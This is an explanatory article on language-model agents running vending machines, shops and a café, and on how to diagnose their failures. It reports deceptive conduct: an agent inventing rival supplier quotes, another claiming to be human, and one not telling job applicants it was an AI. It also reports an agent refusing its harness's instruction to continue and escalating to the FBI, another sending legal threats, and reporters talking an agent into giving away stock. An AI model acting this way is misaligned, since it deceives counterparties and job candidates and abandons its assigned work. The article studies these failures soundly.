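# Recurring failures of language-model agents that manage businesses

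## The experiments in which language models ran businesses

Large language models are computer programs trained on huge collections of text to produce new text. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known products that use them. Since early 2025, companies and university groups have put such models in charge of small businesses for weeks or months at a time. Some of these businesses are simulated. The real ones include vending machines in offices, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

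The models handle most single tasks in these businesses well, but many of the businesses lose money, and the same failures recur. Over long periods, the model's actions drift away from its goal and its earlier decisions. It makes claims and promises without any basis, gives in to customers and suppliers, keeps poor accounts, and repeats mistakes that have already cost it money. It is unclear to what extent better instructions and tools can fix these failures, and any answer depends heavily on the details of fewer than a dozen experiments.

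### One day at a vending machine

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an order or change a price. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop. In each round it reads its situation, calls a tool (a command, such as "send this email", that other software carries out) and receives the result. The software around the model is the *harness*, which many papers call scaffolding. It consists of the model's instructions, tools and memory, and the rules for when the model runs.

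*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has an agent run a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. On a typical morning, the harness sends the agent a list of yesterday's sales and a notice of any new email. The agent reads its email, which might include a wholesaler's price list, and checks what is left in storage. If the cola is running low, it emails the wholesaler with product names, quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge, and the goods arrive a few days later. For physical tasks, it instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human helper and can count the items in the machine, fill the slots, collect the cash and change the prices. Each step moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. When nothing is left to do, the agent calls a tool that ends the day.

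These tasks are easy individually but difficult to keep up for months. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its *context window*. In most of their experiments, Backlund and Petersson limited this to the latest 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the agent lost access to older text. For example, it could not use in the third month a price that a supplier had agreed to in the first, unless it had stored the price and read it again.

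Agents therefore keep *memory notes*, text that they save to a file or scratchpad so they can still read it after the original has left the context window. Vending-Bench provides a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries, and a database that the agent can search by meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original test, wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day and never reread any of them, though Backlund and Petersson think the writing itself may have helped it reason.

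### The simulations

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems. *Andon Labs*, a profile by its investor Y Combinator, lists the founding year as 2023 and the team size as ten. The company published Vending-Bench in February 2025. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots. A *run* is one complete attempt, from the starting money to the end date or bankruptcy. In Vending-Bench, a run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The limit is on messages, not days, so an agent that uses fewer messages each day gets further into the year. The longest run reached day 222. Backlund and Petersson planned five runs for each model and scored each run by the agent's final net worth, which included cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale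 price.

The simulation also has to supply the *counterparties*, meaning anyone the business deals with. When the agent writes to the address of a real wholesaler, another language model, GPT-4o, writes the reply using facts about that wholesaler from a web search. A formula determines what customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales fall as the price rises. The program multiplies the base sales by a factor for the gap between the actual and the reference price, then by factors for weekday, month and weather. A last factor rewards a varied range of products but cuts sales by up to half if the range is too wide. The program then adds random noise and caps the result at the stock in the machine. An agent can learn patterns in customers' purchases, such as busy weekends, but neither the agent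 nor the customers can persuade the other.

For comparison, one person did the same job through a chat window for five hours, with no preparation, and finished with $844, well below the best model's average. A single person's result is weak evidence of how people in general would do.

In November 2025 Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, which runs for a simulated year instead of stopping at a message limit. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, a description by the research institute Epoch AI, the new version adds suppliers that try to cheat, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs has also had agents run competing vending machines while emailing one another under pseudonyms. In the summer 2026 round, covered in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated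 vending competition* (2026), the winner, Claude Opus 5, averaged $11,182.

Other groups have since built their own simulations. In the vending setup, an agent that sets a wrong price sees sales drop the next day. He, Jain and colleagues (2026) saw this as a weakness and designed *YC-Bench* so that mistakes would show up later. Their agent runs a start-up for a year with $200,000, picking contracts from a marketplace and assigning employees to them. Every finished contract raises the salaries of those who worked on it, so the payroll keeps growing. A missed deadline costs the company 35% of the advertised reward and lowers its standing. About a third of the clients are traps. Once the agent accepts their contract, the simulation increases the work until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. The agent can recognize these clients only from a record of failed jobs.

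The agent has to keep that record in its scratchpad, because the context window holds only the last 20 turns. The harness shows the model the scratchpad at every turn, so, unlike in Vending-Bench, the model sees every note it has kept. He and colleagues ran twelve models three times each. For comparison, they also ran a *rule-based baseline*, a fixed program without a language model that always takes the best-paid contract, assigns every employee to it and moves the clock forward. A model that does worse than this baseline has gained nothing from its reading and planning.

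Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) extend the start-up's run to 500 days in *CEO-Bench*. Their agent, which they built at Princeton University, uses a programming interface to reach the company's databases, management tools and social media, so it can write its own code to analyse the business.

Two further simulations put the agent in charge of an online shop for 365 days. *MerchantBench* (2026) runs eight models under two harnesses, three times for each pairing. One harness, ReAct, is a bare loop over 26 shop tools. The other, Hermes, adds code execution, planning, memory and a way to manage reusable skills. This design helps show where a failure comes from, because a consistent difference between the same model's results under the two harnesses points to the harness. Besides money, the benchmark scores fines, store ratings, problem orders, and whether the agent keeps its listings active through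 the year.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tests eighteen models, with five runs each and a stake of 100,000. Its products, suppliers and calendar come from a real e-commerce platform. In Vending-Bench, GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, so some of the variation between runs may come from the supplier and not from the agent. *E-Commerce Bench* avoids this problem by using a fixed program to set every price and concession that a supplier offers. A language model only puts them into words.

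### The real businesses

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices, and talk with customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. Its emails reached only Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, posed as the wholesaler.

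A second phase followed later that year with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), lists the additions to the harness: a system for tracking customers and orders, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser, reminders, and payment links that let the agent collect money before it ordered anything. An agent named Seymour Cash joined Claudius as chief executive, and another, Clothius, designed merchandise. The business spread to New York and London, and Anthropic lent a machine to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* so that outsiders could try to make the agent fail. Because the model, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, it is hard to attribute any improvement between the phases to one of them.

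Andon Labs then opened a physical shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and, as Observer reports, gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Market opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, games and snacks. Customers tell Luna what they want over a corded telephone and pay on an iPad. Human employees stock the shelves and look after the shop floor. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay whatever Luna does. The Andon Café in Stockholm, also from 2026, has a similar setup, with an agent called Mona and two baristas. The café took in about $1,068 in its first week and was still not profitable months later, according to Kenh14's Vietnamese news report *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026).

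| Setting | Model | Length | Starting money | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Nine models, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini | 2,000 messages | $500 | Net worth |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Successive leading models | One simulated year | – | Money balance |
| YC-Bench | Twelve, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | One simulated year | $200,000 | Final funds |
| CEO-Bench | Leading models of 2026 | 500 simulated days | – | – |
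| *MerchantBench* | Eight, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 simulated days | – | Net assets, reliability, sustained activity |
| *E-Commerce Bench* | Eighteen, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 | 365 simulated days | 100,000 | Total assets and six capabilities |
| Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month | Blank in the published instructions | No fixed score; net value over time |
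| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Several months | – | No fixed score; weekly profit |
| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening | Since April 2026, on a three-year lease | $100,000 | Profit |
| Andon Café | An OpenAI model, after an upgrade | Since 2026 | – | No fixed score |

Andon Labs was involved in every one of the real businesses and built both versions of Vending-Bench, so much of the evidence about these failures comes from one small company. It tests AI for safety, which gives it a reason to publish failures. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), it has also begun to offer the platform behind its shops to other organisations through a waiting list. That gives it a commercial reason to play failures down. YC-Bench and CEO-Bench are useful partly because other people built them.

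The office customers were also unusual, because many worked at AI companies and enjoyed tricking the agent. Andon Labs reports in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that there were several such attempts on most days at every location, and acknowledges that this may make the experiments less realistic. Andon Market and the café are open to the public, so they are closer to normal trade.

### Profit and loss

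Project Vend lost money in its first phase. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes, which had started as a joke among the staff and become popular, and then offered them for less than it had paid. Anthropic published a chart of the shop's value but did not state the total loss in the text. By late August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of several companies, with combined sales of a little over $14,000. It said that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its own staff regularly intervened.

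In the second phase, weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. Observer reported that the business eventually became profitable, but Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the business still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. Anthropic also mentioned that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which may explain part of the recovery. The machine at the *Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt, according to Slashdot, after the reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock.

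Andon Market has lost money since it opened. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop had lost $13,000 before the end of April, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. Luna later estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000.

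In August, *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, an Entrepreneur article that follows a *New York Times* report, reported a loss of $62,000 after four months. A month later, a reporter from the news site SFGate visited the shop, where monitors display the sales to the dollar, and wrote that the original $100,000 was down to $60,000, which would be a loss of only $40,000.

The two figures are very unlikely to describe the same account, since the shop would have had to earn $22,000 in a few weeks, and the reporter found it empty on a sunny afternoon. Luna's estimate of a $6,300 to $8,300 monthly shortfall comes to between $31,500 and $41,500 over five months, which roughly fits the SFGate figure. The $62,000 averages $15,500 a month over four months, which is more than the shop's estimated running costs even if it had sold nothing. It probably includes one-off spending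 such as building work and opening stock, or the cost of running the model, but neither article gives a breakdown. Between 40% and 62% of the starting money had gone by the end of the summer.

It is harder to say how much of that loss is Luna's fault, because the founders chose the premises and the rent alone roughly equals the shop's estimated revenue. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, cites Luna's calculation that the shop must take in about $500 a day to break even, around twice its estimated sales. A competent human might well have lost money there too. Nobody has run the same shop under a human manager, so the loss alone is weak evidence of how well Luna manages, and the particular decisions that led to it are better evidence.

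### What the agents did competently

Claudius was good at finding suppliers from the start. When an Anthropic employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. It adopted a customer's suggestion to sell special items by pre-order, and it refused orders for sensitive goods and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. By the second phase it could reliably find an item, set a price with a margin and complete the sale if the customer was acting in good faith. Clothius made a decent profit on many of its products. It even made money on some of the metal cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought.

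The agents have also hired people. Luna advertised on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers, but it did not always tell applicants they were talking to an AI. It also found painters through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, its agent posted the job, screened applications, interviewed candidates and made the offers. Backlund told Observer that Luna was good at setting prices and handling logistics.

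Some agents also managed their simulated businesses competently. In its best Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its products' remaining units and average daily sales, and noticed the weekend sales peak that the designers had built in. The strongest agents in CEO-Bench write programs that forecast customer losses, billing dates and future cash under different scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol, the top earner in E-Commerce Bench, ended with about fourteen times its starting money.

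Andon Labs itself obtained the permits for Andon Market. In Stockholm, Mona applied for an alcohol licence, but in the name of a human employee of Andon Labs.

People filled many other gaps of this kind. In Project Vend, the agent had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to approve each purchase. Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day on orders, prices and staff schedules, most of them without human input, and that broken tools and strategic questions go to a human "Board". But Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, told *IEEE Spectrum*, in remarks that Slashdot quotes, that it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He still called Luna a "decent manager".

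## What makes a failure deep or shallow

When an agent sells a product for less than it paid, the fix depends on the cause. If the agent could not see the cost, its owner can show it the cost. If it saw the cost and cut the price to please a customer, its developer may have to train it differently. If it had every relevant fact and still could not work out a sensible price, the problem may be a limit of current language models.

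### Three grades

A *setup failure* disappears when someone changes the instructions, the tools or another part of the harness without changing the model. A *training failure* persists through those changes but disappears when the developer trains the same kind of model differently, for instance by rewarding sound business decisions. Both are *shallow* because fixing them doesn't require a new kind of model. A *deep failure* persists through changes to the harness and the training, and through several generations of models.

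A failure's depth determines who can address it. A shop owner can often fix a setup failure alone, but has to wait for the developer to fix a training failure. If the failure is deep, a person needs to keep control of the decision.

After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic sorted the possible remedies for Claudius's mistakes in a similar way. It expected better prompts and tools to fix many of them and general improvements in the models to help as well. It also thought that training models specifically to manage businesses might help in the longer term. These were forecasts, and observing the agent's failures is not enough to test them.

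Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the subject can fail an exam from anxiety, and one who cheats can pass without knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf, who use this example in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), argue that researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction to question whether a success proves competence, and seldom to ask whether a failure hides it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes up their list of reasons why a model might perform below its ability: extra demands that have little to do with the skill, limits on computation, and interference from other processes inside the model. Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early example, in which adding "think step by step"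 to a prompt enabled models to solve whole categories of reasoning problems that they had otherwise failed.

A failure can be deep even when the model has the ability it needs. A model might be able to calculate a margin but fail to do so whenever a customer pleads for a discount. If nobody can get it to use the ability reliably, the business loses money just as it would if the ability were missing. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open problem how to tell whether a model lacks an ability or has it but does not use it.

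If a single change reliably removes a failure, the failure was shallow. Unsuccessful attempts can't prove that a failure is deep, however many there are, because the next prompt or training method might work. Calling a failure deep therefore means only that nothing tried so far has reliably removed it.

### Five tests

The most direct test of whether a failure is deep or shallow is to change one part of the setup, keep the model the same and count how often the failure recurs. In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues changed the whole harness, moving Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from a minimal one to their developers' coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse, possibly because the instructions in those harnesses suit software engineering. Someone who had tested only the commercial harnesses would have blamed the models for poor results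 that were partly due to the harnesses.

In YC-Bench, He and colleagues found that scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success, but this correlation is weaker evidence than an intervention would be. Good notes may well have caused the success, but a more capable model might both take more notes and choose better contracts. Running the same model with and without its scratchpad would help separate these explanations.

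Some interventions remove a failure without improving the agent. If the checkout software rejects every price below cost, the shop stops selling at a loss whatever the agent decides. That may satisfy the owner, but researchers can learn about the model only if the agent is still able to make the mistake.

A second approach is to shorten the task. If the failure then vanishes, it probably comes from the length of the run, for example because old information has left the context window. The comparison has to use mistakes per day rather than the share of runs ruined, because a longer run gives the agent more chances to fail even if it never gets worse. An agent with a constant 1% chance of a ruinous mistake each day will make at least one in 26% of 30-day runs and in 97% of 365-day runs.

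*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) varies the length that a task requires and tracks how the mix of failure types shifts, which is a better design than simply counting failed runs. Chen and colleagues also cut the CEO-Bench run from 500 days to 50, and every model they tested still finished with less cash than it started with. They concluded that most models are weak even at pursuing a short-term goal. That is plausible, but a start-up with no customers has to pay for development and advertising before subscriptions bring in money, so even a well-run one might have less cash after 50 days than it started with.

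Another test of a failure's depth is whether it fades in newer models that nobody has trained for the task. If it does, general progress was enough to remove it. Andon Labs wrote in February 2026 that the best models no longer struggled with long-term coherence, which it had designed Vending-Bench to measure (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*).

Progress is not always steady, though, so a comparison of two successive models can show either improvement or decline. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 had also largely stopped using deceptive negotiating tactics, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes their return in the next model the company reported on. Outsiders also cannot easily know what a developer trained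 a model to do, although Anthropic did state that it had not trained a model specifically as a shopkeeper for the second phase of Project Vend.

A fix should also work in a new setting. An instruction not to give away metal cubes may not stop the agent from giving a customer a free hat. Anthropic created a new setting when it let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the setups from both phases. If a fix works only where its designers first tried it, it has probably corrected one case and left the general weakness in place.

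Finally, fixing one failure can produce the opposite one. An owner can stop an agent from granting unwise discounts by telling it to refuse every discount, but it will then also turn away a customer who would have bought fifty items for a small discount. The agent refuses more often but is no better at telling a good request from a bad one. To tell whether its judgement has improved, a researcher has to count both the bad requests it grants and the good ones it refuses. Judgement has improved if one number falls and the other does not rise.

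An agent judged only by how much money it makes can seem to have overcome a weakness when it has only moved to the opposite extreme. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5, the winner of the summer 2026 competition, invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. An agent that refunds almost nothing avoids paying false claims, but it will also reject most valid ones.

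Opus 4.8 could be an example of the reverse, a model that became more honest and also more trusting. But Andon Labs found that it did much better when set to reason less. At the maximum setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so the harness had to condense its history more than twice as often. The company hypothesizes that the model lost information each time. If so, some of what looks like misplaced trust is a memory problem that a lower reasoning setting reduces.

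### An invented example

Suppose an agent runs a gift shop (the figures are invented). In the first month it sells 1,000 items, 200 of them (20%) below cost. The owner then changes the pricing tool to display each item's cost. In the second month the agent again sells 1,000 items, but only 20 (2%) below cost. In the third month the shop adds engraved mugs, a new kind of product, and the agent sells 15% of the mugs below cost.

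Unless the agent was deliberately clearing old stock, the 20% means something is wrong, but the figure alone is not enough to tell why. The agent may not have known the costs, or it may have known them and given in to customers.

If nothing else changed between the two months, the fall to 2% shows that most of the problem was a setup failure. Sales held steady at 1,000 items, so there is no sign that the agent simply raised all its prices too far. But the agent may only have kept each price above the number on the screen, without working out what the business has to recover from each sale. The problem with the remaining 20 items may also have a different cause from the one the display prevented with the other 180.

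Nobody knows how often the agent would have underpriced the mugs without the display, so the 15% does not mean that three quarters of the original failure has returned. The display still prevents most of the losses if the rate without it would have been 60%, but does nothing for mugs if that rate would have been 15%.

The next check is what the tool displayed. For each engraved mug, the shop pays for the plain mug, the engraving and the postage. If the tool showed only the price of the plain mug, the agent had incomplete information, and adding the other two costs to the display is another easy fix. If the tool showed all three and the agent didn't add them up, the fault is in how the agent uses what it knows. Even that would not make the failure deep, because different training might remove it.

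Now suppose the owner fixes the problem with the mugs, and the same thing happens with gift baskets and then with pre-orders. Each failure is shallow, because a small change to the tool removes it. Yet the agent never works out for itself which costs to include, so a person has to anticipate each new case. The record could accurately be described as a series of easy repairs or as a single persistent failure. Deciding between these descriptions requires testing whether any change to the instructions, tools or training enables the agent to handle a product that nobody prepared it for.

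### Weaknesses of the experiments as evidence

None of the experiments comes close to applying all five tests to one failure. Many of Project Vend's customers enjoyed tricking the agent, so the number of giveaways is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would get one. It is better evidence of how the agent copes with people trying to exploit it, whom any public shop will eventually meet. The staff eventually pressed less for deals, but Anthropic says this was largely because they had moved on to other tricks.

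Anthropic wrote that Claudius did worse than one would expect of a human manager, but no human ran the shop under the same conditions. A person receiving the same requests from colleagues might also have given away some stock. Vending-Bench's one human participant got through 67 simulated days, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average, so their final balances cover different periods. Backlund and Petersson expect that people's results would vary much less from run to run than the models' did. They base this partly on the participant's own estimate that bankruptcy would be very unlikely, which is weak evidence.

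Comparisons with people can also be unfair to the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants in some experiments get instructions and practice trials while the models get no examples. Vending-Bench avoided this problem by giving its human participant no preparation.

Anthropic changed both the model and the harness in the second phase of Project Vend, so the results cannot separate setup failures from the rest. *AgenticSTS* (2026) makes a more careful comparison. It tests five versions of an agent that differ in their instructions, stored skills and memory, and freezes the stored material during the test. The paper acknowledges that one step in the comparison still changes several features of the prompt at once. Anthropic could have learned more by giving the new tools to only some of its machines at first, although the locations had different customers.

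Simulations are easier to repeat, but their designers have to decide how suppliers and customers react. *Business Arena* (2026) says that a simplified market is easier to score but leaves out much of what makes business difficult. Chen and colleagues object that the language model playing the suppliers in Vending-Bench can reward an agent's unrealistic promises. For example, an agent might get a discount by promising a huge order that it could never pay for. The discount would raise its score, even though such promises could ruin a real company's relations with its suppliers.

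Fixed rules prevent this but make negotiations less natural. *BizAgentBench* (2026) keeps a language model as the customer and separately assesses how stable the model's behaviour is. This is a useful check on consistency, but a consistent simulated customer can still behave unlike a real one.

Most of the simulations run each model only three or five times. If each run independently has a probability *p* of breaking down, the chance of *n* runs without a breakdown is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that breaks down in 45% of runs therefore has about a one in twenty chance of completing five runs without a breakdown, and a model that breaks down in 63% of runs has about the same chance of completing three. A model with a perfect record could still break down in almost half of all attempts, or more.

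The choice of run to report also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its best CEO-Bench run with $11.3 million but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Chen and colleagues show all three runs but base most of their analysis on the best one. That is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but a poor guide to what an owner should expect. They also used the same random seed (the number that fixes a simulation's chance events) for every run, so the results give little information about how a model would cope with different luck.

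The funniest episodes get the most attention, and they are especially hard to interpret. In May 2026, Landymore wrote in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) that the agent at the Andon Café was driving it out of business, and described an order of 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Three days later, PYMNTS covered the same café in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. That is too little information to conclude that the business was either failing or booming. Anthropic was more careful when Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and declined to draw conclusions about future AI agents from one example.

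An anecdote shows that a failure can happen, but not how often or why. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that the café's agent reordered supplies because its earlier orders had dropped out of the context window. She may be right, but the decision that caused a failure is hard to find even with a complete record of the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews attempts to automate this search. In one collection of failed runs, the root cause typically lay 48 steps before the end, and the best method identified the exact step only 13.2% of the time. In another collection, of 2,518 human-annotated runs, the best of six leading models found the first mistake in less than a third of them. A more reliable test of Petersson's explanation would be to rerun the café's agent with a list of past orders always in view and see whether it still buys the gloves.

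## Loss of coherence over long runs

An agent is *coherent* if its actions stay consistent with its goal, the facts and its earlier decisions over a long run. Agents have lost coherence in three ways. In a *derailment*, the agent stops running the business and does something irrelevant or nothing at all. In *fading activity*, the agent still makes sensible decisions but makes fewer and fewer of them, so prices go out of date and shelves stay empty. In *drift*, the agent may be as busy as ever, but its decisions no longer serve the goal.

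Losing coherence is different from forgetting. An agent forgets when a fact leaves its context window and it does not retrieve the fact from its notes. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, forgot an attendance policy for its staff but went on running the shop. An agent that has forgotten a supplier's price can ask for it again. But an agent can lose coherence even when every relevant fact is still in its context window. Better notes may prevent forgetting, but they do little for an agent that misinterprets what it has just read.

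### From a late delivery to the FBI

The most vivid breakdowns come from the original Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which tested models that are now old. The table shows each model's average and worst net worth, the average day it stopped selling, and the average day its context window filled up.

| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Sales stopped (day) | Window full (day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
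| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

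Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its starting $500 on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. It increased its net worth in three of five runs, compared with four of five for o3-mini. Gemini 1.5 Flash made money in one run and failed within days in the other four. On average, every model stopped making sales long before its run ended.

Most of the breakdowns began with a delivery. When the agent places an order, it receives an email with the expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it treats the goods as delivered, although they may not arrive until later in the day. It then tells the second agent, which handles physical tasks, to fill the machine, and that agent reports an error because the goods are not in storage.

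At this point the agent infers that something has gone badly wrong and starts trying to solve a problem that does not exist, when it could wait for the email confirming the delivery or check the storage again in the afternoon. Meanwhile the machine stays empty and sells nothing, which looks like further evidence of a disaster.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, followed this pattern. The agent also wrongly assumed that ten days without sales would end the business, when the rule was ten days without paying the $2 fee. It searched the web for emergency contacts, wrote to an executive team about a "critical system failure", and finally announced that it was closing the business.

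The agent believed that it had shut the business down, so when the simulation kept charging the daily fee, it reported the charges to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". Whenever the agent did not use a tool, the harness sent a standard reminder to continue its mission. The agent refused, saying that the business was dead and the matter now belonged to law enforcement. It later declared the business physically non-existent, and its last message was blank. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

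Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before an order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The supplier did deliver the goods, but the agent never checked again and based everything it did next on this mistake. It emailed the supplier every day threatening legal action and shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second. At one point it demanded $30,926.50, the correct total of $272.50 for the goods, $154 for 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of the business. The agent could still add and keep track of the days, so a general loss of ability does not explain the breakdown.

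The worst o3-mini run also started with a delivery that had not yet arrived. After a long attempt to find someone who could resolve the issue, the agent began to write its tool calls as ordinary sentences. It would announce that it was advancing to the next day without issuing the command in a format the software could execute. It did this for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. The harness kept sending the same reminder to use tools, without mentioning that the format was wrong. A specific error message might have ended the loop, so the setup may have contributed to the failure.

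A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared early on that its business had failed, and hundreds of messages later it was begging for something to do and offering to search for cat videos. It then began to narrate its situation as a story. In the story, the agent listlessly checked its inbox, and the model actually did so. More than 800 messages after declaring failure, it noticed from the date of the delivery email that the email had arrived after its failed attempt to fill the machine. It tried again, succeeded and made some sales.

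### Whether full memory explains the breakdowns

The limited context window is an obvious possible cause. Language models often perform worse as their input grows longer, and an agent in Vending-Bench accumulates text until its window is full. After that, the contents change but the length stays the same, so if length were the only cause, agents should break down while the window is filling.

Many models did not stop selling when their context windows filled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full, and o3-mini for 34 days. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window was full. Across the nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped. They concluded that growing input length could not by itself explain the breakdowns.

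The correlation is much weaker evidence than the individual gaps because it rests on only nine averages. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.167 among nine points runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. The result also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its window until day 111. The correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, which suggests that its figures may come from a single run.

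Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that full windows cause breakdowns. An agent that writes little each day takes more days to fill its window. It also takes more days to reach any given number of messages, so if it breaks down after a certain number, it will break down later. The two dates could therefore be correlated without either event causing the other.

Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. One would expect the opposite if forgetting were the main cause, but each setting had only five runs, and only two of those at the standard setting increased the agent's net worth. The agents with small windows did not use their note-taking tools noticeably more than the others, so extra notes do not explain their better results.

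These tests mainly address the length of the input. They do not rule out forgetting, because a full context window keeps losing old text, and an agent could lose an important supplier's address long after the window first filled. The traces provide better evidence about forgetting. The agents that derailed over a delivery still had the expected date, because they acted on it. Their mistake was to treat an expected delivery as a completed one.

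Memory may still matter for newer models, as Andon Labs suspects it did for Opus 4.8 at the maximum reasoning setting.

### Errors that lead to more errors

One possible reason a small misunderstanding can grow into a report to the FBI is that a language model continues the text it is given, and in an agent much of that text is the model's own earlier output. If that output contains mistakes, the model may make more like them.

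In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each word a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" stood for 14 and "chair" for −30, the total after both words would be −16. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

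Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model made the right addition to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Errors carried forward in the sum therefore did not cause the decline.

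To find out why accuracy falls over long runs, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. When the history contained no errors, any decline by turn 100 had to come from the length of the text. Small models still declined, but the largest, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed almost perfect. As the researchers added more wrong answers to the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, including in the largest models. They call this effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its earlier answers contain mistakes.

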